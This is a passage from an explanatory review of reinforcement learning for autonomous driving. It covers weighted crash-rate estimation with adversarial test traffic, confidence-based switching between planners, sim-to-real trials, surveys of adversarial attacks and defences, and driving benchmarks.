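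In one of the crashes that the network learned to cause, a vehicle cut in and made the car brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second vehicle used the opening to change lanes and hit the car. The 28 decisions in between made no difference. Removing them and joining up the rest let the algorithm connect the crash directly to the first move.

Traffic that causes as many crashes as possible can reveal a car's weaknesses, but not how often it would crash in normal traffic. In the main tests, the virtual vehicles therefore followed a model of ordinary driving fitted to recordings of human drivers. Only selected vehicles made hostile moves, at selected moments and with a known probability. The university's own account (Michigan Engineering, 2023) presents cheaper testing as the main benefit.

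### How weighting recovers the crash rate

The correction is a standard statistical technique called importance weighting. Let P(x) be the probability of a sequence of traffic events x in ordinary driving and q(x) its probability in the test. After n tests, the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) Σ W(x), summed over the tests that ended in a crash, with W(x) = P(x)/q(x)

In an invented example, a driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary tests, and the car crashes in a fifth of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then 1 in 50,000. If the test traffic instead cuts in dangerously in 1 test out of 10, then 1,000 tests contain about 100 dangerous cut-ins and about 20 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001/1,000, which is also 1 in 50,000. About a million tests in ordinary traffic would be needed to produce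 20 crashes.

When the virtual vehicles make several decisions in a test, the weight is the product of P/q over all those decisions. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as the test traffic can produce every sequence of decisions that could cause a crash in ordinary driving.

Feng and colleagues derived the traffic network's reward from the variance of the crash-rate estimate, because being correct on average is not enough if individual results vary widely. In theory, the ideal test traffic would cause a crash every time, with each kind of crash in its natural proportion. Every test's weight would then equal the true crash rate, so a single test would be enough. Building such traffic would require already knowing the crash rate, but training can bring the traffic closer to this ideal.

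A test that causes more crashes is not necessarily better. When Feng and colleagues collected training data with the same traffic policy they were improving, crashes became more frequent but the weighted estimate came out too low. They avoided this underestimate by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy.

The table compares how many tests each method needs to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence.

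| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, ACM track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

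Estimating the crash rate in ordinary traffic to within 30% at 90% confidence takes about (1.645/0.3)² = 30 crashes. On the two-lane motorway, the car crashed in only 1.58 of every 10 million tests, so observing 30 crashes would take about 190 million tests.

### What the track results leave open

Feng and colleagues checked the method by also running 234 million tests in simulated ordinary traffic. Based on the observed crash rate, these tests contained only about 37 crashes. The method's weighted results agreed with the ordinary-traffic results, but so few crashes give a margin of error of about 27 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, so the check could have missed a moderate bias.

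Nobody can run 25 million ordinary tests on a track, so the estimates for the real car can't be checked against ordinary testing. They also depend on few crashes. Assuming the usual formula for the margin, 156 tests give a 30 per cent margin only if at least 16 per cent of them, or about 25, ended in a collision with a virtual vehicle.

A small sample can also appear more precise than it is. If the cut-in example includes a second danger that occurs in 1 of 100,000 ordinary tests and always causes a crash, the true crash rate rises by half, to 3 in 100,000. Unless the test traffic makes this danger more frequent, there is a 99 per cent chance that it never appears in 1,000 tests. The estimate then stays near 2 in 100,000, and its margin of error does not reflect the missed danger. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, a single crash with a weight of about 1 raises the estimate about 50-fold.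 The method is still unbiased, but this means only that its estimates would average to the true rate over many repetitions of the whole experiment.

Weighting also cannot correct a poor model of ordinary driving. If real drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the model assumes, the estimate in the example is half the true rate, however many tests the car completes. Feng and colleagues varied traffic and road layout but not weather. A virtual car reflects no light or radar, so the tests measure the car's decisions much more than its ability to detect things.

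Measuring a crash rate is easier than adversarial training in one respect, because unavoidable collisions don't have to be excluded. Training on them can make a policy too timid, but they belong in a crash rate because human drivers have them too. Weighting counts each one at its natural frequency.

### Using the learned policy only when confident

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars*, ran a learned policy on a real vehicle alongside a conventional rule-based planner. The learned policy takes control only when the planner seems to be performing poorly and confidence in the learned policy is high. With this limit, even a partly trained policy could improve the car's driving.

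In *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) developed this into a system that keeps learning from data it collects while driving. They claim that further training always improves or maintains its performance, and that at every stage it does at least as well as the default planner. They tested the system in simulation and on an experimental vehicle, which they also demonstrated at the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics.

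In a simplified version of the rule, the learned policy takes control only when a cautious estimate of its average return exceeds the planner's average. Suppose the planner averages a return of 10 per left turn, and the learned policy has averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 20. After 25 recorded turns, the standard error is 4 and the lower 95 per cent confidence limit is 12 − 1.645 × 4 = 5.4, so the planner keeps control. After 400 turns with the same average and standard deviation, the limit is 10.4, so the learned policy takes over.

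This resembles pessimism in offline learning, but the car has a known alternative when the data are too thin. Rare crashes are again the weakness, because a confidence estimate based only on the spread of recorded returns leaves out crashes that were not recorded. If none of the 400 turns ended in a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 0.75 per cent by the rule of three. At that rate, a penalty of 300 per collision would lower the true average return by 2.25, more than the learned policy's lead of 2.

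Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider how too little training data and errors in fitting the network may make a policy do worse than expected. They use a baseline policy to limit the possible loss and apply the method to an unprotected left turn.

Neither of these sources of uncertainty covers a false sensor reading. In the earlier left-turn example, an oncoming car was 56 m away but the sensor measured 70 m. A confidence system that receives the same reading would base its confidence on past data from 70 m gaps. If those data are plentiful and the results were good, the system hands control to the learned policy, and the car turns into the 56 m gap. The conventional planner would probably make the same mistake, so switching to it would not help. Changes in driving conditions cause a similar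 problem, because good results on dry roads are weak evidence of how the policy will perform on ice.

The timing of the switch also matters, because a planner that can handle a car waiting at the line may have no good option if it regains control when the car is halfway across the oncoming lane. The system therefore has to assess its confidence in the whole manoeuvre before starting it.

### From CARLA to a delivery van

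In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) put a learned policy in control of a Ford E-Transit, a full-size electric van, on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin. They trained the policy entirely in CARLA and did not adjust it on real driving data. They tested it on 23 December 2025, at no more than 15 km/h.

The main obstacle was model mismatch. In CARLA, the policy observed a perfect map of its surroundings from above, while the van used only its front camera. Huang and colleagues did not train against a worst case. They made the real inputs and controls resemble those in training instead:

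1. A pretrained network labels the road, vehicles and other objects in the camera image, and a geometric formula projects them onto a map seen from above.
2. The policy chooses a path curvature and a target speed instead of steering and throttle positions. A conventional controller converts these into commands that suit the van's wheelbase and response.
3. Training in CARLA first accustoms the policy to the new controls, using the perfect map, and then to the cruder map from the camera.

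Calibrating the van took about half an hour. Huang and colleagues compared two policies, both trained with a reward that rates camera images against descriptions of good and bad driving. For one policy, the reward also included a penalty when a vision-language model recognised a hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead. This model was used only during training. Each policy attempted each task 20 times.

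| Task | Successes, fuller reward | 95 per cent interval | Successes, simpler reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 18 of 20 | 68 to 99% | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a static obstacle | 16 of 20 | 56 to 94% | 5 of 20 |
| Responding to a stop sign, with or without a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 51 to 91% | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver had to intervene in 4 trials with the better policy and in 16 with the other. In the last two tasks, the gap is too large to be chance, which suggests that the reward mattered a great deal. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in the first task could be chance.

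A system that needs intervention in a fifth of trials at walking or cycling speed is far from driving safely. The learned policy may also be only partly responsible for the successes, because a separate safety layer applied full braking if an obstacle came within a set distance or the van strayed too far from its lane. When Huang and colleagues replayed recorded images from the stop-sign task, the better policy's requested speed averaged 32.4 km/h on clear frames and 30.0 km/h on frames where the system detected a hazard. They caution that replaying single frames only approximates driving, but a drop of 2.4 km/h would not stop the van. A road test that counted the safety layer's interventions separately would show how much braking the policy did itself.

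The crude map was a serious handicap. It overlapped with CARLA's true map by 35 per cent for road surface and by less than 1 per cent for vehicles. In simulation, the original policy completed 17 of 30 long drives with the perfect map. The full system completed 8, and the original policy connected to the camera without adaptation completed 6. Huang and colleagues describe the improvement from 6 to 8 as a 35 per cent relative gain, but a difference of two drives could easily be chance. The full system also collided in 9 drives, compared with 6 for the unadapted policy.

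The van did better than the simulated car because its tasks were short and separate, while the simulated routes were 3 km long with dense traffic and signals. In four simulated towns that the policy had not trained on, it succeeded in at most 10 per cent of drives, with or without the adaptations. It failed there because it had learned only one town's roads, so perfect sensing and control would not have helped. The paper's theorem bounds only the loss from sensing and control errors.

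### Self-play in real traffic

The self-play policies described earlier drove only in simulation, and deployment in Tartu was still a goal for Sisask and colleagues. Xiaomi's driving team (2026) reports in *DriveZero* that a policy trained with self-play has driven a small fleet of vehicles in real traffic.

This policy, DriveRL, receives the positions of nearby road users, a local map and two points on the route ahead. Training the benchmark version took about 21 hours on 96 GPUs, with up to 196,608 simulated worlds running at once. Each world starts from a recorded scene, but the policy learns from its own driving, not by imitating the recorded driver.

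Most other vehicles in the benchmark version follow a written formula or their recorded paths. Self-play brought little benefit on nuPlan, which Xiaomi's team attributes to the benchmark's own formula-driven traffic. The team still used self-play for the road version because copies of the policy react to the car more naturally than formula-driven vehicles do. If they are right, a developer who relied on benchmark scores would have left out self-play even though it matters on the road.

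The road version also trained with randomised conditions and with recorded output from the cars' own perception system, including its errors. Training on these real errors is better preparation than training on the independent noise used in most corruption tests, but it does not cover errors that an attacker would choose.

There is little evidence from the road. Xiaomi's team describes driving on a crowded urban road and provides a video, but reports no distance, intervention count or crash rate. Even 1,000 km without a crash would show only, with 95% confidence by the rule of three, that the policy crashes less than once every 333 km. The drive also did not test the camera-only planner named in the paper's title. That planner learned from DriveRL's simulated driving, and its published results come from benchmarks.

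DriveRL also has an optional safeguard similar to confidence-based switching. At each decision, it can sample up to 63 alternatives to its usual action, simulate the next second of driving for every candidate, including the usual action, and estimate the total reward of each. It switches to an alternative only if that action's estimated reward is higher by a fixed margin. This raised the mean nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57. The margin reduces the risk of switching because of a small estimation error, but it provides no guarantee, since the same learned value function estimates the reward after that second.

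### Attacks on live data

Neither the van nor Xiaomi's cars faced an adversary. The 2026 study *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* comes closer to an attack on a moving vehicle. It fed live vehicle data to policies trained to imitate recorded driving at intersections. The study altered the policies' inputs while they ran, but the policies never controlled the vehicle.

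Such a test is safe because the policy doesn't control the vehicle, but for the same reason it can't show how errors build up. If an attack made a policy in control accelerate by 0.1 m/s² too much, the car would be 1.25 m too far forward after five seconds, and its later observations would differ too. In the live test, the next observation comes from a vehicle that the policy isn't driving, so the error never accumulates. The test can show that an attack changes the policy's output, but not whether the car would crash or recover.

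These experiments leave a gap in the evidence for adversarial training, since none shows whether a policy like IGCARL or CARRL keeps its advantage on a real car. The policies under attack did not drive, the van and Xiaomi's cars ran learned policies without an attacker, and the Michigan car faced hostile traffic but ran conventional software.

### Commercial cars and road incidents

Demontis and colleagues remark in passing, in a security survey, that companies such as Waymo and Tesla use reinforcement learning in their cars. The remark is not a statement from the companies, and it does not specify which decisions a learned policy makes. Reinforcement learning could choose the route, when to change lanes or the steering angle. It could also train only the simulated traffic in which a company tests its cars, as in Michigan, where no learned policy was driving. These uses carry very different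 risks, so knowing that a company uses reinforcement learning is little help in predicting what would happen if a sensor reading were wrong. Xiaomi's account is more informative because it identifies the policy, its inputs and what it controls.

Official road statistics are also hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues cite California's reports for 2021, in which the leading automated vehicles had about one disengagement, where the automated system stops driving and a person takes over, per 50,000 miles. They compare this with about one crash per 530,000 miles for human drivers and conclude that automated vehicles were substantially less safe. But most disengagements are not crashes. If one in ten would have ended in a crash without the takeover, the two rates would be about equal, and the real proportion can't be determined from the statistic. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider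 the measure biased. The figures are also five years old, so they are weak evidence about the cars of 2026.

If a crash report describes only an automated car's movements, investigators cannot tell which part of the system failed. When a car hits a trailer parked across its lane, for example, the perception system may have missed the trailer, the policy may have kept the car moving despite the detection, or the brakes may have responded late. To find the cause, investigators would need the recorded observations, the policy's chosen actions and the commands that reached the brakes. A later software update would not identify the cause either, because a company can add a rule that stops the car for trailers without establishing which part failed.

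Evidence of an attack is even harder to obtain, because a deliberately altered reading and a faulty one can look identical in the log. Investigators would need separate evidence of tampering, such as a manipulated object at the scene or signs of an intrusion into the car's software. None of the vehicle tests described above included a commercial robotaxi service, so they do not show whether a learned policy has caused a crash on a public road or whether anyone has deliberately attacked one.

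## What surveys and shared benchmarks show

Most of the teams described so far tested their own methods against attacks or traffic they had designed. Surveys compare many published studies, and shared benchmarks test several methods under the same conditions, so both can help show whether the results hold more widely.

### Attacks and defences in the Demontis survey

Demontis and colleagues first released their survey in 2022 and have since extended it to 86 studies. Its two main tables list 46 papers on attacks and 35 on defences, with four papers appearing in both. Demontis and colleagues do not explain how they searched for papers, so the totals are a poor guide to how much work exists on each topic.

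The surveys sort attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. An attacker may want to make the policy act wrongly, stop it from learning its task, or steal it by copying its behaviour. Some attackers have full access to the network, while others can only watch what the car does. Attackers also differ in when they can act and what they can change, such as observations, actions, rewards or the surroundings. A designer who expects a particular threat can look up which defences researchers have tested against it.

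Thirteen of the attack papers concern driving or traffic control. Nine of these target end-to-end systems, and only three corrupt the training process. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, and few considered whether an attacker could produce the disturbance physically or compute it fast enough to use against a moving car. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the danger to real vehicles remains uncertain.

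The survey is less reliable on driving defences. It gives their number as one in one passage and two in another. The two are CROP on a straight road and a 2025 method for cooperating vehicles at an intersection. Both counts omit DARRL and Wang's attack detector, which the survey's own table lists. The table also lists the intersection method twice, with different descriptions of how it learns.

Demontis and colleagues found no defence that anyone had tested on a real vehicle. They suggest cost may be the reason, since a self-driving car easily costs more than $20,000. Cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because small robot cars such as Duckietown's are far cheaper.

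### Almost nothing on recorded driving

According to Demontis and colleagues, all but one of the algorithms in the survey are on-policy or off-policy, and the exception is offline. An on-policy algorithm learns only from the current policy's driving, while an off-policy one also reuses older experience. Both normally keep collecting new data.

The survey's tables mark three studies as offline, and only one of them involves falsified training data. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) is listed as on-policy but is also offline, because "batch" is another word for offline. It is the survey's only driving-related study of falsified training data, and it concerns choosing a route rather than handling traffic.

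The survey has the same gap in its coverage of defences. Five of the 35 defence papers deal with poisoned training data, and the survey lists none of them as offline. Its reference list leaves out BAFFLE, COPA and Robust IQL, which do address the offline problem. Results from online learning don't carry over, because a defence that relies on fresh experience cannot help an algorithm that has only a fleet's old logs. The best evidence on corrupted driving records therefore remains the robot experiments and the few CARLA lane-keeping tests described earlier.

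### Where the taxonomies disagree

Schott and colleagues released their survey in 2024 and have since added work from as late as 2026. They classify attacks by whether they alter the policy's observations or the dynamics of its environment, and they divide the second group by when the attack occurs. For example, if an adversary moves a nearby vehicle after a car has decided to change lanes but just before the manoeuvre takes effect, the car acts on outdated information. If the adversary moves the vehicle just after the manoeuvre takes effect, the car can account for the new position in its next decision. A car travelling at 14 m/s and making four decisions a second covers 3.5 m between decisions.

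Their survey leaves out altered rewards because a finished policy no longer uses them. That is reasonable for attacks on a finished policy, but it excludes much of the research on corrupted data. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat rewards as one of four targets, alongside states, actions and the model itself. Surveys that define an attack differently can therefore reach different conclusions about which threats researchers have neglected.

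The disagreements over defences matter more to a designer. Demontis and colleagues count distillation, which trains one network to imitate another, as a practical defence because it adds no delay while the car drives. Schott and colleagues warn that it leaves a policy open to strong attacks. Schott and colleagues also describe robust reinforcement learning as a principled way to certify that a driving policy performs acceptably, whereas Demontis and colleagues call adversarial training a heuristic without formal guarantees. "Heuristic" is the more accurate description of methods such as IGCARL and CARRL, which have no certificate.

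CROP applies smoothing each time the policy chooses an action, as Schott and colleagues correctly describe, so it delays the car's decisions. Demontis and colleagues instead classify it as regularisation, a change made during training, and prefer such defences because they do not slow decisions.

Some surveys also blur differences that matter in traffic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces robustness as protection against model mismatch and other disturbances, but its driving example is a defence against altered observations. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) instead traces attacks from the affected component to the failure of the whole vehicle. This is more useful to a manufacturer, since a changed network output does not always cause a crash.

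*Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo thesis, surveys deep learning and reinforcement learning. It finds a "porous boundary" between safety and security, because natural disturbances and attacks can both destabilise a policy. Current standards treat the two separately. Demontis and colleagues note that ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI in road vehicles, deals mostly with unintentional failures and does not model an attacker.

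The thesis also presents an attack that makes an adaptive cruise control overconfident, and a defence that adjusts unsafe throttle and brake commands. It reports consistent improvements in safety, but the attack, the defence and the simulator used to evaluate them all come from the thesis itself.

### SafeBench's selected crashes

In *SafeBench*, Chejian Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) tested driving policies in CARLA on eight types of dangerous situation, including unprotected left turns and other drivers running red lights. Four generators produced 3,140 scenarios. The team ran four standard algorithms through all of them and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the algorithms crashed.

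All the policies were trained only in ordinary traffic. The table shows three of them. The overall score combines ten measures of safety, progress and driving style. A higher score is better.

| Measure | PPO | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, ordinary scenarios | 0.819 | 0.830 | 0.833 |
| Overall score, dangerous scenarios | 0.622 | 0.518 | 0.497 |
| Collision rate, dangerous scenarios | 60.3% | 78.3% | 82.9% |
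| Share of route completed, dangerous scenarios | 75.1% | 67.0% | 64.8% |
| Red lights run per dangerous scenario | 0.287 | 0.231 | 0.216 |

The collision rates are high largely because of how the scenarios were selected. If at least two of four policies crash in every scenario, their average collision rate is at least 50 per cent, however good they are elsewhere. The ranking may also be biased, because some generators search for dangerous scenarios by attacking a stand-in policy, and the team used a SAC policy for this. SAC then had the highest collision rate of the three.

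The scores of the four policies tested by Xu and colleagues are not evidence of a general trade-off between ordinary and dangerous driving, although Xu and colleagues see one. PPO scored best in danger and below SAC and TD3 in ordinary traffic, but by at most 0.014. DDPG, the fourth algorithm, was by far the worst in ordinary traffic, with 0.603, and did no better than the others in danger, with 0.498.

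PPO also ran the most red lights. It probably met more lights because it got further along its routes, but its rate per completed route was also the highest, at 0.38, compared with 0.34 for TD3 and 0.33 for SAC.

The policies in the table observed only four numbers: the distance to the next waypoint, their own speed, their rate of turn and whether a vehicle was in front. None of these would reveal a car approaching from the side, so some crashes were probably due more to missing information than to poor decisions. The comparison also includes no robustly trained policy, so it cannot show whether robust training helps.

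### Robust Gymnasium's separate tests

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers over 60 tasks in which users can disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment. Disturbances can be random or adversarial and can occur at every step or only occasionally. Almost all the tasks involve robots. The closest to driving is Car Racing, a simple video game with one car alone on a track.

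Noise in observations or actions quickly reduced the performance of PPO and SAC on a running robot, particularly when they had trained without noise. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, still did much worse when gravity, wind or the robot's body changed than when they stayed constant. In another test, false observations chosen by a language model harmed PPO more than random noise did.

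Two methods did comparatively well. RSC was more robust than two competitors, ATLA and DBC, on two tasks with a robot arm. PCRPO was more robust than CRPO, a similar method, to disturbed actions and false feedback about safety. Both results need independent confirmation, because two of the benchmark's authors helped to develop RSC and two helped to develop PCRPO.

The tasks also suited RSC, which its developers designed to handle misleading correlations. Both tests changed two properties together, such as an object's position and colour. ATLA trains against altered observations, so these tasks did not test its main strength.

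Gu and colleagues tested none of the specialised robust methods on every type of disturbance, although their software was designed to allow this. The comparisons between these methods also applied the disturbance during training, so they show how well a method learns in disturbed conditions but not how well it handles a disturbance absent from training.

### Driving benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

*V-Max* (2025) compares three kinds of driver on 294 recorded Waymo scenes. One learned by reinforcement learning (SAC), one learned by imitating human drivers, and the third, PDM, follows written rules. In the disturbed test, random noise changed how each scene began. The figures are percentages of scenes.

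| Driver | Collisions, normal start | Collisions, noisy start | Off road, normal start | Off road, noisy start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Imitation | 8.9 | 32.8 | 5.8 | 27.6 |
| PDM | 4.4 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

The imitation policy did far worse from a noisy start because the noise put it in situations its human examples did not cover. SAC had learned from its own mistakes and could usually recover. It is less clear how SAC compares with the rule-based PDM, since the noise added about four collisions for SAC and three for PDM. *V-Max* also shows SAC reacting to a hostile vehicle, but leaves a full test to future work because the attack method does not apply to most scenes.

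*DriveMLP* (2026) reports a similar result for disturbed actions. Its planner, which trained on the consequences of its own driving, still scored above 82 on a nuPlan test under strong noise, while Diffusion Planner dropped to nearly 40. Half of Diffusion Planner's training samples were altered to teach it to recover, but the alterations were fixed in advance and could not adapt to its mistakes.

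Learning from rewards does not guarantee better driving than imitation. *DriveMLP* notes that the reinforcement learning baselines supplied with Waymax did worse than imitation, while *V-Max* reports the opposite. Both use Waymo recordings, so the difference probably lies in the algorithms, rewards and tuning, and a single baseline is weak evidence about a whole approach.

*DIVER* (2025) adds reinforcement learning to a planner that imitates human driving. On the hard version of the NAVSIM benchmark, which includes a stage with altered situations, it outscored two other planners but reached only 26.8. None of these three comparisons tested the policies against an attacker who chose the worst disturbance.

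No driving method in these benchmarks has been tested against each of false observations, changed vehicle physics and hostile drivers. The lane-keeping policy of Ma and colleagues probably comes closest, but it was tested on an empty road. A method that resists one disturbance does not always resist another, even when both affect the same input. When Fan and colleagues added random noise to observations, DARRL's actions sometimes changed by more than 0.2, while IGCARL's never changed by more than 0.15. If the action scale runs from −1 to 1, these values correspond to about 1.5 and 1.1 m/s², so the difference is modest.

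### What a count of papers leaves out

A survey table lists a defence without showing how well it works. DARRL has one row in the table by Demontis and colleagues, although its results differed widely between IGCARL's experiments and CARRL's. If the original study used a weak attack or a badly tuned baseline, the same problem affects the survey, and including more such studies does not correct it.

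Surveys also miss most failed experiments. Suppose 20 teams each test a defence that does nothing, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a misleadingly good result. On average, one team will appear to succeed. If only that team publishes, a survey will include its good result but not the other 19 results.

Failed attacks are also hard to publish, so the published record can make driving policies look more fragile than they are. The emphasis on successful defences makes the policies look better protected, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.
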